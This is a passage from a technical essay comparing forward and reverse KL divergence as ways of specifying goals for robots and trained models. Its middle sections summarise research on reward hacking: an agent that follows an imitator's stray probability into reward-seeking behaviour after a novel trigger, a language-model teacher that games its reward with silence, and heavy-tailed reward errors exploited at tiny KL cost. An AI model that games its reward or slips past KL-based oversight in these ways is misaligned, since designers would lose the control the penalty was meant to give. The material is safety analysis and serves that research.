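From one in a million downwards, each thousandfold cut adds about 0.069 nats. The safe robot wins the comparison only if the designer sets the probability below about one in 70 billion. In general, if an outcome that happens at a small rate δ is to cost C nats, its target probability has to be about

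p = δ exp(−1 − C/δ).

If a disaster happens one time in a thousand, its target probability p has to be about 10⁻⁴⁷ for it to add even a tenth of a nat to the divergence. Few designers could defend a number that small, and a designer who means that the disaster must never happen should set p to zero.

The divergence also does not depend on how bad the outcome is. If the target gives a visit to the canteen the same one-in-a-million probability, going there on 1 per cent of nights produces the same divergence as the fires, 0.082 nats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that when a language model is trained on answers that a program checks, a KL penalty limits how much the model changes, "not the direction of that change".

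### Four mistakes in a target

The most dangerous mistake under forward KL is accidentally giving a harmful outcome some probability. Suppose the designer gives fires a probability of 0.001. One available robot never starts fires and otherwise divides its nights exactly as the target specifies. Another starts a fire on 1 per cent of nights and divides the rest poorly, in the proportions (0.8, 0.15, 0.05).

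| Robot | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, well-divided nights | 0.001 | infinite |
| Starts fires, badly divided nights | 0.206 | 0.233 |

Minimising forward KL selects the robot that is worse in every way. The property of forward KL that Li and colleagues rely on to preserve acceptable outcomes also preserves unacceptable ones if the target includes them by mistake. Under reverse KL, the same mistake does little damage, because a robot that avoids an outcome altogether incurs a penalty no greater than about the probability the designer gave it.

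Omitting a good outcome from the target does more harm under reverse KL than under forward KL. If the designer leaves out the loading bay, a robot that checks it one night in twenty has an infinite reverse KL, and training will push it to stop. Its forward KL is only 0.051 if it divides the remaining nights as the target specifies. Forward KL doesn't prevent the visits, though it gives the robot no reason to discover the loading bay. The same applies to the inventions that worried Byrnes.

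Wrong target weights on common outcomes affect the two directions similarly. Swapping the weights of the gate and the warehouse, to give a target of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), raises the reverse KL of the (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) robot by 0.145 and its forward KL by 0.167. The directions differ more when the wrong weight is on a rare disaster. If the target gives fires a probability of 0.001 instead of one in a million, the reverse KL for starting fires on 1 per cent of nights falls from 0.082 to 0.014, while the forward KL falls only from 0.010 to 0.007. Reverse KL loses most of its protection against fires, although its penalty is still about twice that of forward KL.

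The fourth mistake, which often looks like good engineering, is to smooth the target by adding a small constant to every probability so that the logarithms stay finite. With no zeros left in the target, reverse KL gives forbidden outcomes only a finite penalty, while forward KL makes them compulsory, because the divergence is infinite if the agent never produces one of them. If a completely safe policy is available, smoothing does more harm under forward KL, because it rules that policy out. If every policy carries some risk, smoothing does more harm under reverse KL, because forward KL never prohibited anything. But in that case reverse KL is infinite for every policy without smoothing, so the designer may need some smoothing to compare them.

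Small amounts of smoothing can also add up. If a designer adds one in a million to each of a million outcomes and rescales, half of the target's probability comes from the smoothing. A designer who needs smoothing can restrict it to acceptable outcomes and leave the forbidden ones at zero. Bell curves and exp(u/T) targets with finite utilities have no zeros even without smoothing, so reverse KL doesn't prohibit any outcome under them.

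### Stray probability in a learned imitator

Many targets are learned from data, and a learned model rarely assigns an outcome exactly zero probability. Suppose a designer trusts certain people never to do something dangerous, trains a model to imitate them, and lets an agent pursue a reward as long as KL(agent‖imitator) stays small. This is reverse KL with the imitator as the target, and companies have used much the same arrangement to fine-tune language models. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this limit on KL becomes unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and weights each by its plausibility.

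In an unfamiliar situation, such an imitator can't be certain what its demonstrator would do, so it has to give some probability to acts the demonstrator would never take. The agent can raise those probabilities and incur only the logarithmic penalty. The penalty is smallest for simple acts, because a predictor that favours simple explanations is especially slow to rule them out. "Do whatever earns the most reward" is a simple rule to state, even when following it takes great skill.

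In the proof, the imitator treats every computer program that makes predictions as a hypothesis about the demonstrator, and each extra bit of code halves a program's initial weight. For every program, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the arrival of a particular kind of email, and then predicts reward-seeking actions. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two programs because their predictions have been the same. Once the event happens, the agent can follow the reward-seeking program indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.69Δ nats, or 69 nats if Δ is 100.

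More training data helps surprisingly little. It can only make past events familiar, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly as data accumulates.

An agent can stay close to an imitator that is itself close to a safe policy, yet be far from the safe policy, because the KL divergences are measured in different directions. Training the imitator minimises KL(demonstrator‖imitator), which only slightly penalises small probabilities on outcomes the demonstrator never produces. If the demonstrator never causes a certain accident and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, the error adds about 0.001 nats to this divergence. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL(agent‖imitator) of zero and causes the accident one time in a thousand, but its KL(agent‖demonstrator) is infinite.

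Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the imitator. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long exchange of silences earned a high total reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the unmodified model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model's teaching better in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat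 agent and 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat agent.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that the imitator gave this behaviour too high a probability. Their doubt is a guess about the training data, and Mixtral, the imitator, is not an ideal Bayesian predictor. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that reward-seeking is simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. It does show an agent diverging from the imitator once to enter a strange pattern, then continuing the pattern with almost no further KL divergence.

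A commenter on the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* thought that a KL penalty to the real trusted policy should work, but agreed that nobody can implement one. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that errs toward probabilities that are too low. It gives each act the lowest probability that the act has under any of a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a human for help. If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an act more probability than the demonstrator does, so any act that the demonstrator rules out gets zero. The difficulty is computational, since nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large model.

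### Heavy tails

A second problem remains even if the reference policy is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that the reward an agent can gain while staying within a small reverse KL of a reference depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how quickly very high scores become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(tx) times the probability of scoring above x goes to infinity for every positive t.

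Their general result is that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward M and any limit ε above zero, some distribution has an average reward above M and a reverse KL from the reference below ε. One can construct such a distribution by raising the total probability of all outcomes with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward rises by roughly c or more. The reverse KL is roughly (c/t) ln(1/P), where P is the reference's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) can be small compared with t, so a suitable choice of t makes the reverse KL as small as one likes.

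As an invented example, suppose the reference's probability of a reward above t is 1/t² for t ≥ 1, so the average reward is 2. Let c be 100.

| Threshold t | Reference's chance of exceeding it | Agent's chance | Agent's average reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 202 | 0.128 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 202 | 0.0017 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000001 | 202 | 0.00002 |

In the bottom row, the agent behaves almost exactly like the reference, except that one time in a million it does something that gets an enormous score. If that score is an error in the reward function, the average score is excellent but the designer gets nothing of value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

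With a light tail, a fixed KL budget allows only a bounded increase in average reward, and that increase shrinks to zero as the budget does. If the error in the reward is also independent of the outcome's true value, gradually weakening the KL penalty keeps raising the true value. Kwa and colleagues say this independence does not seem to hold in practice.

The theorem shows that bad distributions exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the language model and raise the average score by only 0.026. The divergence is this large because the language model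 gave that string a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, far smaller than any probability a designer is likely to write by hand.

### From reference policies to target distributions

Both results concern an agent that maximises a reward while staying near a reference policy. A target distribution contains the whole goal, so a designer cannot apply them without some translation. The algebra is short. Maximising E[R] − β KL(q‖p₀), where R is the reward, p₀ the reference and β the weight of the penalty, is the same as minimising reverse KL to the target

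p(x) = p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends viewing language model training this way, with the reference as a starting belief that the reward updates. If the reference gives a fire one chance in a million, and the reward function mistakenly scores it 10β above everything else, the formula raises the fire's probability in the target to about 2 per cent. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, Z is infinite and the formula gives no target.

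A designer who writes p directly and has the agent minimise only the divergence avoids this inflation. The agent can accept a higher risk of disaster only in exchange for a closer match to p elsewhere, as in the comparison between the clumsy robot and the one that starts fires. If the designer adds a task reward or a penalty that accumulates over time to the divergence, the agent can also accept that risk for more reward or a smaller penalty, and both results apply again with p as the reference.

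Cohen and colleagues' argument also applies to any target learned from examples, including the records of human decisions in the proposal that Byrnes criticised. A good predictor will give some probability to things that nobody in the record would do, so the designer has to set those probabilities back to zero by hand. The argument doesn't apply to outcomes that the target itself gives zero probability.

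The heavy-tail theorem holds for any quantity with a heavy tail, so the designer can also apply it to losses. If the target includes accidents with heavy-tailed losses, some outcome distributions can be arbitrarily close to the target and still have an enormous average loss. Forward KL is no better at detecting them. In the table above, it is about 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001, lower than reverse KL in each row. Comparing outcomes instead of actions does not help either. Kwa and colleagues point out that the weakness remains when the KL is computed over how often each state occurs. A small divergence is therefore a poor guide to expected damage unless the designer also limits how bad a single outcome can be.

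### Replies to the heavy-tail result

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept the diagnosis and replace KL with the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, this is

D(q‖p) = ln [Σ q(x) (q(x)/p(x))^(α−1)] / (α − 1),

and it approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. Because the ratio q/p now enters as a power, a large ratio on a rare outcome is expensive. At order 2, the robot that starts fires on 1 per cent of nights against a target of one in a million costs 4.6 nats, compared with 0.082 under reverse KL. In the heavy-tail table, every row costs about 9.2.

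Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the increase in average reward for tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), suitably scaled, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as the 1/t² in the example. The limit also applies only to the reward the agent is trained on, so the outcomes may be no better.

Their experiments do suggest better outcomes with a Rényi penalty. They trained a small language model on scores from one reward model and checked its answers with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which kept the ranking of answers intact. With a KL penalty, the training scores generally kept rising while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores typically rose and levelled off. They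 found the same pattern at orders 2 and 4 in another test, where a model learned to produce token sequences that exploited a reward model's flaws.

The main experiment used artificial heavy tails, and both experiments used another reward model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight for every Rényi order. Since Rényi divergence above order 1 is never smaller than KL, some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

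Changing the direction of KL is a less promising response. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that reverse KL, forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to both, all fail to preserve a variety of strategies when used as penalties to keep a language model near a reference. It also finds that forward KL is vulnerable to excessive rewards. Its illustration uses a network with only 24 parameters, so the argument depends mainly on the mathematics.

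### Checking the worst outcomes

A designer can find most of these problems before training by listing the worst outcomes and calculating the penalty for each. The target probabilities should come from the final program, since smoothing and rescaling may have changed the values the designer wrote down. For each outcome, the designer chooses an intolerable rate and calculates the penalty at that rate under both directions of KL divergence, then does the same for an agent that never causes the outcome. For the guard robot, the list might look like this.

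| Outcome | Target probability | Intolerable rate | Reverse cost at that rate | Forward cost at that rate | Reverse cost if it never happens | Forward cost if it never happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injures someone | 0 | 0.001 | infinite | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts a fire | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | infinite |
| Blocks an exit | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.001 | infinite |

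The designer then compares the penalties at the intolerable rate with the differences in divergence between ordinary policies. A badly divided week of patrols adds 0.194 nats of reverse KL, so the penalties of 0.082 for fires and 0.014 for blocked exits are too low. If some policy can avoid these outcomes entirely, the designer should set their target probabilities to zero and use reverse KL. If none can, the designer needs a separate limit on how often they happen, or a divergence that penalises large values of q/p more heavily. Under forward KL, an infinite penalty in the last column means the robot has to cause that outcome sometimes. Setting the target probability to zero removes that requirement, but the injuries row shows that it gives almost no protection under forward KL, so the designer needs a separate limit there too.

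The same calculation is also useful for good outcomes that the designer might have forgotten. If the reverse KL penalty for one of them is infinite, the target assigns zero probability to a useful outcome.

The infinite penalties in the table affect training only if the agent experiences the relevant outcomes. A robot that injures someone on one night in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a thousand trial nights without an injury, and an estimate of reverse KL from those nights would not reflect the risk. Forward KL can miss outcomes in a similar way when the agent generates its own samples. Li and colleagues compute it over their model's 27 attempts at each prompt, so a result that never appears among them adds nothing to the total. For the worst outcomes, the designer should estimate q from fault analysis or stress tests, since ordinary trials will usually miss them.

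## When the target cannot be reached: committing or hedging

A designer can give every rare outcome a sensible probability and still write a target that the agent cannot reach. If the robot fails half the time it tries to get onto the roof, no policy will put it there as often as the target specifies without using extra nights to try. The robot then has to fall short somewhere, and it can either commit to the goal it achieves most reliably or hedge.

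Hedging can mean randomising between goals or settling on a compromise that achieves neither. Suppose the target is for a robot to spend half its nights at the gate and half at the warehouse. The robot could randomise by tossing a coin each evening to choose where to go, or compromise by parking every night in the yard halfway between the two. Whether forward KL produces compromises, as it is reputed to, depends on which outcome distributions the agent can produce.

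### Stopping between two peaks

Conkey and Hermans produced the compromise in a simulation of a car-like robot driving around obstacles. The target was a mixture of two bell curves centred on different places. They planned with ordinary cross-entropy and with a forward version, which averages −ln q over the target. The forward version differs from forward KL only by the target's fixed entropy, so it leads to the same plan as forward KL. With the ordinary version, the robot drove to one of the two peaks, and which one depended on the solver's initial guess. With the forward version, it stopped between them.

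The robot stopped there because the planner described its final position with a single bell curve. The length of the journey largely fixed the curve's width, so the planner could change little except the centre. In one dimension, with centre m and standard deviation s, −ln q(x) equals (x − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant. Its average over the target is smallest when m is the target's mean, regardless of how probable the target makes that point. With two equal peaks the mean is halfway between them, and with a 70:30 split it is three tenths of the way from the larger peak to the smaller.

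Suppose the peaks are 10 metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot scatters around its aim point with the same standard deviation.

| Robot's behaviour | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the same peak | 24.3 | 0.69 |
| Always stops halfway | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Tosses a coin and goes to one of the peaks | 0 | 0 |

If only the top two rows are available, minimising forward KL sends the robot to a place where the target's density is more than 100,000 times lower than at either peak, while minimising reverse KL sends it to one of the peaks. If the robot can also toss a coin, minimising either direction selects the bottom row.

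A planner that could also widen the bell curve would do better on forward KL but not much better at the task. The best single curve has a standard deviation of 5.1 metres and a forward KL of 0.94. With that spread, the robot would end within two metres of a peak on only 39 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent under the target.

Conkey and Hermans conclude that most planning problems call for one particular peak, so the reverse direction is usually preferable. They suggest the forward direction for tasks such as surveillance, where a robot may need to be near several targets at once. But a distribution with peaks at the targets describes that goal poorly. With two targets, the designer could instead define the outcome as whether both are in range, and assign a high probability to both being in range. The planner would then have a reason to choose the halfway point, and to avoid it if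 a wall blocked the view.

A robot that commits to one goal may choose the less probable one simply because the search began nearby. With a 70:30 target and well-separated peaks, going to the smaller peak has a reverse KL only 0.85 nats higher than going to the larger one. A solver that improves its plan in small steps cannot use this difference if it would first have to cross the improbable region between the peaks. Starting the solver from several guesses and comparing the results reduces the risk.

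### Randomising between policies

If an agent can produce the outcome distributions q₁ and q₂, it can also produce λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂ by following the policy for q₁ with probability λ and the policy for q₂ otherwise. Its reachable set is therefore convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The set of single bell curves is not convex, because a mixture of two separated bell curves has two peaks. A planner restricted to one bell curve can't hedge by randomizing between two policies, so it can hedge only with a single curve that compromises between the two outcomes.

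A convex reachable set also rules out local optima like the one where the solver got stuck. KL divergence in either direction is a convex function of q, so if no small change in q can improve a plan, that plan is the best overall. An algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters can still get stuck, because mixing the parameters of two networks doesn't mix their outcomes.

The robot also has to randomise at the right time. Suppose one goal lies 100 steps to the left, another lies 100 steps to the right, and the robot has 100 steps. If it tosses a coin once and keeps going in the chosen direction, it always reaches a goal. If it tosses a coin before every step, it still goes left half the time on average, but it typically ends within 20 steps of where it started, compromising between the goals instead of reaching one.

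Density steering, a branch of control theory, shows how to build controllers that randomise properly. *Density Steering of Gaussian Mixture Models for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2023) describes a controller that moves the distribution of a system's state from one mixture of bell curves to another. The controller calculates how likely the initial state is to have come from each starting curve, then uses those likelihoods to draw a starting curve and a destination curve at random. It applies a planned sequence of control inputs for that pair, plus corrections proportional to the initial state's distance from the centre of the chosen starting curve. In a linear system, controls of this form turn one bell curve into another, so the final distribution is a mixture whose weights depend on how often the controller chooses each destination. With these policies, the steering problem reduces to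 a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

*Constrained Multi-Modal Density Control of Linear Systems via Covariance Steering Theory* (2025) uses the same kind of randomised policy for problems with constraints. This policy has to remember the initial state, but *Schrodinger Bridges and Density Steering Problems for Gaussian Mixtures Models in Discrete-Time* (2026) gives one that needs only the current state and achieves the same cost on density control problems. In the 100-step example, a robot without memory could toss a coin at the start and then keep moving away from the centre. These methods show that steering to several peaks doesn't require stopping between them, though the linear theory doesn't directly cover a car turning among obstacles.

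*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence, from outside control, that forward KL does not inherently settle between peaks. The researchers trained a diffusion sampler, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into samples from a target, to minimize forward KL between the true and learned versions of the whole noise-removal process. They tested it on mixtures of 40, 80 and 120 bell curves, and on simulated clusters of up to 55 particles. It matched the targets better than earlier neural samplers on every distance they measured. But a sampler can place a point anywhere, while an agent has to get there through its environment. The result therefore concerns the flexibility of the model and doesn't show what happens when the environment is the obstacle.

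### How much each direction hedges

Even an agent that can randomise freely may be unable to reach its target. Suppose a repair robot can attempt one of two jobs each day, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time at job A and 50 per cent of the time at job B. The designer wants the two jobs completed equally often and failures kept to 2 per cent, so the target probabilities of completing A, completing B and failing are (0.49, 0.49, 0.02).

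If the robot attempts A with probability w, its outcome distribution is

q = (0.9w, 0.5(1 − w), 0.5 − 0.4w).

It fails at least 10 per cent of the time whatever w is, so it can't match the target. Setting the derivative of forward KL to zero gives

0.49/w − 0.49/(1 − w) − 0.008/(0.5 − 0.4w) = 0,

and w is about 0.493. For reverse KL, the condition is

0.9 ln(0.9w/0.49) − 0.5 ln(0.5(1 − w)/0.49) − 0.4 ln((0.5 − 0.4w)/0.02) = 0,

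and w is about 0.737. Cross-entropy is linear in w and lowest at w = 1.

| What the robot minimises | Attempts A | Completes A | Completes B | Fails | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 49.3% | 44.4% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 0.317 | 0.612 |
| Reverse KL | 73.7% | 66.4% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 0.450 | 0.506 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% | infinite | 0.708 |

The robot minimising reverse KL spends about a quarter of its days on job B, although the label "mode-seeking" suggests that it would always do job A. Only the robot minimising cross-entropy always does A. Reverse KL contains the term q(B) ln q(B), which falls infinitely steeply as q(B) rises from zero. A robot that never completes B can therefore always lower its divergence by attempting B occasionally, unless the attempt risks an outcome to which the target gives zero probability.

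The designer can control how strongly reverse KL favours the reliable job by changing the target probability of failure. In this table, A and B each get half of the remaining probability.

| Target probability of failure | Forward KL: attempts A | Forward KL: fails | Reverse KL: attempts A | Reverse KL: fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49% | 30.3% | 74% | 20.5% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 30.0% | 94% | 12.2% |
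| 0.0001 | 50% | 30.0% | 99% | 10.4% |

Lowering the target probability of failure makes the reverse KL robot commit more strongly to A, but hardly affects the forward KL robot. The designer can't lower this probability to zero under reverse KL, because every policy sometimes fails.

Forward KL is similarly insensitive to how hard the jobs are. Suppose attempts at B succeed only one time in a thousand. With the original target, minimising forward KL still makes the robot attempt B on about half its days, and it fails on 56 per cent of all days. Minimising reverse KL makes it attempt A practically every day. The forward KL policy might be defensible if B is a rescue attempt that nobody may abandon, but it would be unreasonable for a repair shop.

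### Forward KL as a geometric mean

The insensitivity follows from the algebra. Forward KL can be written as

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln p(x) − ln Π q(x)^p(x),

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. The agent can't change the first part, so minimising forward KL maximises the product, which is a geometric mean of the outcome probabilities weighted by the target. For the repair robot, the product is 0.335 under the forward KL policy, 0.293 under the reverse KL policy and zero if it never attempts B.

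Leave failure out for a moment and give A and B target probabilities of 0.5 each. The product is then

√(0.9w × 0.5(1 − w)) = √0.45 × √(w(1 − w)).

The success rates are now only part of a constant factor, so they don't affect the best w, which is 0.5. With more goals, if each attempt aims at a single goal and the success rates are fixed and above zero, the agent attempts each goal in proportion to its target probability. Adding a small target probability for failure changes the answer only slightly, as in the repair example.

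This is the same rule as Kelly betting, named after the physicist John Kelly. Suppose a gambler spreads all her money over the horses in each race. If horse i wins, her wealth is multiplied by the share she bet on it times the odds paid. The odds correspond to the robot's success rates. To maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, she should bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, whatever the odds.

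The forum essay *should we maximize the geometric expectation* explains why growth favours geometric averages. If a bet doubles your wealth or cuts it to 40 per cent with equal probability, it multiplies your wealth by 1.2 on average. But a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.8, so someone who repeatedly stakes everything on the bet will almost certainly be ruined. The essay cites results showing that in the long run a Kelly bettor's wealth exceeds that of anyone using an essentially different strategy by an ever-growing factor.

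That justification requires gains to compound. A gambler's next stake depends on her last result, but a repair robot that fails on Monday has the same chance of success on Tuesday. If the designer only cares how many jobs the robot completes, its successes add instead of compounding, and it should always attempt A. Kelly's result therefore doesn't, on its own, justify forward KL for a robot.

Nash bargaining is a closer analogy. It resolves a disagreement by choosing the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose one customer wants only A, another wants only B, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The product is 0.9w × 0.5(1 − w), which is again highest when w is 0.5. Each customer then gets half of their best possible result, a 45 per cent chance of A for one and a 25 per cent chance of B for the other. Unequal target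 probabilities correspond to unequal bargaining power.

In this scheme, customers gain nothing by exaggerating. If the first customer claims to care a thousand times as much, the product becomes a thousand times larger for every w, and the best choice stays the same. Adding the two customers' benefits would instead give nearly all the weight to whoever claimed the larger numbers. A designer who can't compare the importance of two goals may prefer the product for this reason.

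*unpacking geometric rationality* explains why the parties may want a lottery between actions instead of a single action. A sum of expected benefits changes linearly with the odds of the lottery, so one of the pure actions is always at least as good as any mixture. A product of expected benefits changes along a curve, so its maximum can be at a mixture. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups Nash bargaining, Kelly betting and Thompson sampling (acting on a guess drawn at random from the agent's beliefs) under "geometric rationality", his term for techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average.

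A robot can sometimes hedge in this way without tossing a coin, by committing each morning to the job that suits the weather and so serving both goals over the year. Suppose dry and wet days are equally common. On dry days, attempts at A succeed 90 per cent of the time and attempts at B 10 per cent, and on wet days the figures are reversed. A robot that tosses a coin each morning completes each job on 25 per cent of days and fails on half of them. A robot that attempts A on dry days and B on wet ones completes each job on 45 per cent of days and fails on only 10 per cent. The second robot does better under both KL directions.

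### When the designer is unsure which goal is right

A designer might give the target two peaks because only one goal is right and the evidence doesn't settle which. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the right job. The repair robot has the following chances of completing the right job.

| What the robot minimises | Overall chance | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45% | 90% | 0% |
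| Reverse KL | 40% | 66% | 13% |
| Forward KL | 35% | 44% | 25% |

Hedging with forward KL lowers the overall success rate by ten percentage points, but it gives the robot a reasonable chance of success even if the designer would have chosen the wrong job. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to neglect the right goal completely than to serve it unreliably.

One argument for hedging in the essay on geometric expectations uses a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second inhabited Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. An agent that maximises the expected number of inhabited worlds accepts, because the gamble raises that number from 1 to 1.02, but an agent that maximises the geometric average refuses, because the possibility of zero worlds makes that average zero. The essay's author finds the refusal more sensible. A geometric maximiser is also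 harder to exploit with tiny chances of vast rewards if taking them means risking nearly everything.

The main theoretical objection to geometric maximisation is this same sensitivity to zero. Expected-utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if one option is worse than a second and the second is worse than a third, some lottery between the worst and the best is as good as the middle one. A geometric maximiser violates this when the worst option has a utility of zero. Any lottery that gives that option a positive probability, however small, scores zero, so the agent may turn down a near-certain large gain in favour of something barely above zero. If every real option carries some chance of zero utility, they all score the same.

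Forward KL has a milder form of this problem, because it takes the geometric mean across goals rather than across every chance event. The 50 per cent failure rate at B only lowers q(B). But forward KL is infinite for any policy that gives zero probability to a goal in the target, so even a goal with a tiny target probability can rule out a policy. If a goal is impossible, every policy has infinite divergence and the agent gets no guidance. The essay's remedy is to replace each zero with a small positive number and see which option is best as that number shrinks. An impossible goal then adds the same amount to every policy's forward KL, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A commenter's objection to the essay, that geometric averages break down for negative utilities, doesn't apply to forward KL because probabilities are never negative.

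A geometric mean also responds to proportional changes, so with equal target weights, raising the chance of completing B from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as raising the chance of completing A from 45 to 90 per cent. That suits a designer who wants to prioritise neglected goals, but it will look wasteful to one who wants to finish as many jobs as possible.

Another objection in the essay concerns survival. A thousand people must choose between a 51 per cent chance that everyone lives and a plan that saves 500 of them, chosen at random. Each person is slightly more likely to survive under the gamble, 51 per cent against 50, but the plan that surely saves half has the higher geometric average. The author doesn't think choosing that plan is obviously wrong. The objection is stronger when many agents act independently and pool their results, because the total per agent then approaches the ordinary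 average, and everyone ends up with less if each agent hedges.

These arguments favour hedging when several people each have a claim on the agent, or when losing a goal entirely would be much worse than serving it badly. They favour committing when only one goal is right, the stakes are similar and the agent acts once.

### Reaching a region is a different goal

A designer who will accept any state in a region often writes a uniform target over it. Minimising forward cross-entropy to this target is not generally equivalent to maximising the chance of ending in the region, although Conkey and Hermans state that it is. Their derivation replaces the average of ln q over the region with the total of q over the region. These two quantities can rank plans differently, even though the logarithm of the total ranks them in the same order as the total itself.

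Two cells are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the goal region consists of two cells, each with a target probability of 0.5.

| Plan | Chance of cell 1 | Chance of cell 2 | Chance of reaching the region | Forward cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80% | 0.949 |
| Concentrated | 0.95 | 0.01 | 96% | 2.328 |

Minimising forward cross-entropy selects the plan that misses the region five times as often, because the other plan puts little probability on the second cell. The claim does hold for a single cell. For larger regions, forward cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the chance of reaching the region. With n equally weighted cells, that chance is at least n exp(−C), where C is the forward cross-entropy. The bound is 77 per cent for the spread-out plan and 19 per cent for the concentrated one.

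In Conkey and Hermans's test, the region was a single rectangle and the resulting path looked sensible. A bell curve of fixed width that minimises forward cross-entropy sits at the rectangle's centre, which is also a good place to aim. When the region has two pieces, minimising forward cross-entropy can be a poor way to reach it. Suppose a robot may stop anywhere from 4 to 6 metres to the left or right of a door, and its final position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Minimising forward cross-entropy makes it aim for the door, which leaves it practically no chance of stopping in either piece. Aiming for the middle of one piece would succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

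The designer can avoid the problem by merging all acceptable states into one outcome. The target then gives probability 1 to being inside the region, and forward KL becomes −ln P(inside). This is 0.223 for the spread-out plan and 0.041 for the concentrated one, so the plan more likely to succeed now has the lower divergence.

*Terminal Matters* (2026), a later work on motion planning under uncertainty, directly bounds the chance of success for a ball-shaped or ellipsoidal region around a goal point. For a ball of radius r, the chance of ending outside it is, by Markov's inequality, at most the robot's mean squared distance from the goal point divided by r². This mean squared distance is the square of an optimal-transport distance. If a robot aims at the centre of a circle of radius 1 metre and its final position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction, the bound guarantees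 an 82 per cent chance of success. The true figure is 99.6 per cent if the position is normally distributed. The bound is therefore cautious, and it guarantees nothing once the mean squared distance exceeds r².

### Unreachable grasps

Conkey and Hermans also tested planning when part of the target was out of reach. A simulated seven-joint robot arm had to position its hand to grasp a box of sugar. The target was a mixture of six components, each a cluster of hand positions and orientations around the box. They placed the box at 100 random positions on a table and, for each position, drew 100 hand poses from the target. On average, the arm could not reach 39.53 of the 100 poses.

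They counted a component as unreachable if the arm could reach fewer than half of 100 poses drawn from it. On average, 2.38 of the six components were unreachable, and all six were reachable for only five of the 100 box positions. They then ran their planner ten times for each position without telling it which components were reachable. The planner went to a reachable component 96.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 60 per cent if it had chosen at random.

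The paper calls the loss in this test an approximate cross-entropy without naming its direction. The formula takes representative points from a bell curve and evaluates the logarithm of the other distribution there. The hand had a single distribution of fixed spread and the goal was a mixture, so the loss was almost certainly the ordinary, reverse-type cross-entropy. Because the fixed spread keeps the hand's entropy the same for every plan, minimising reverse KL would give the same result.

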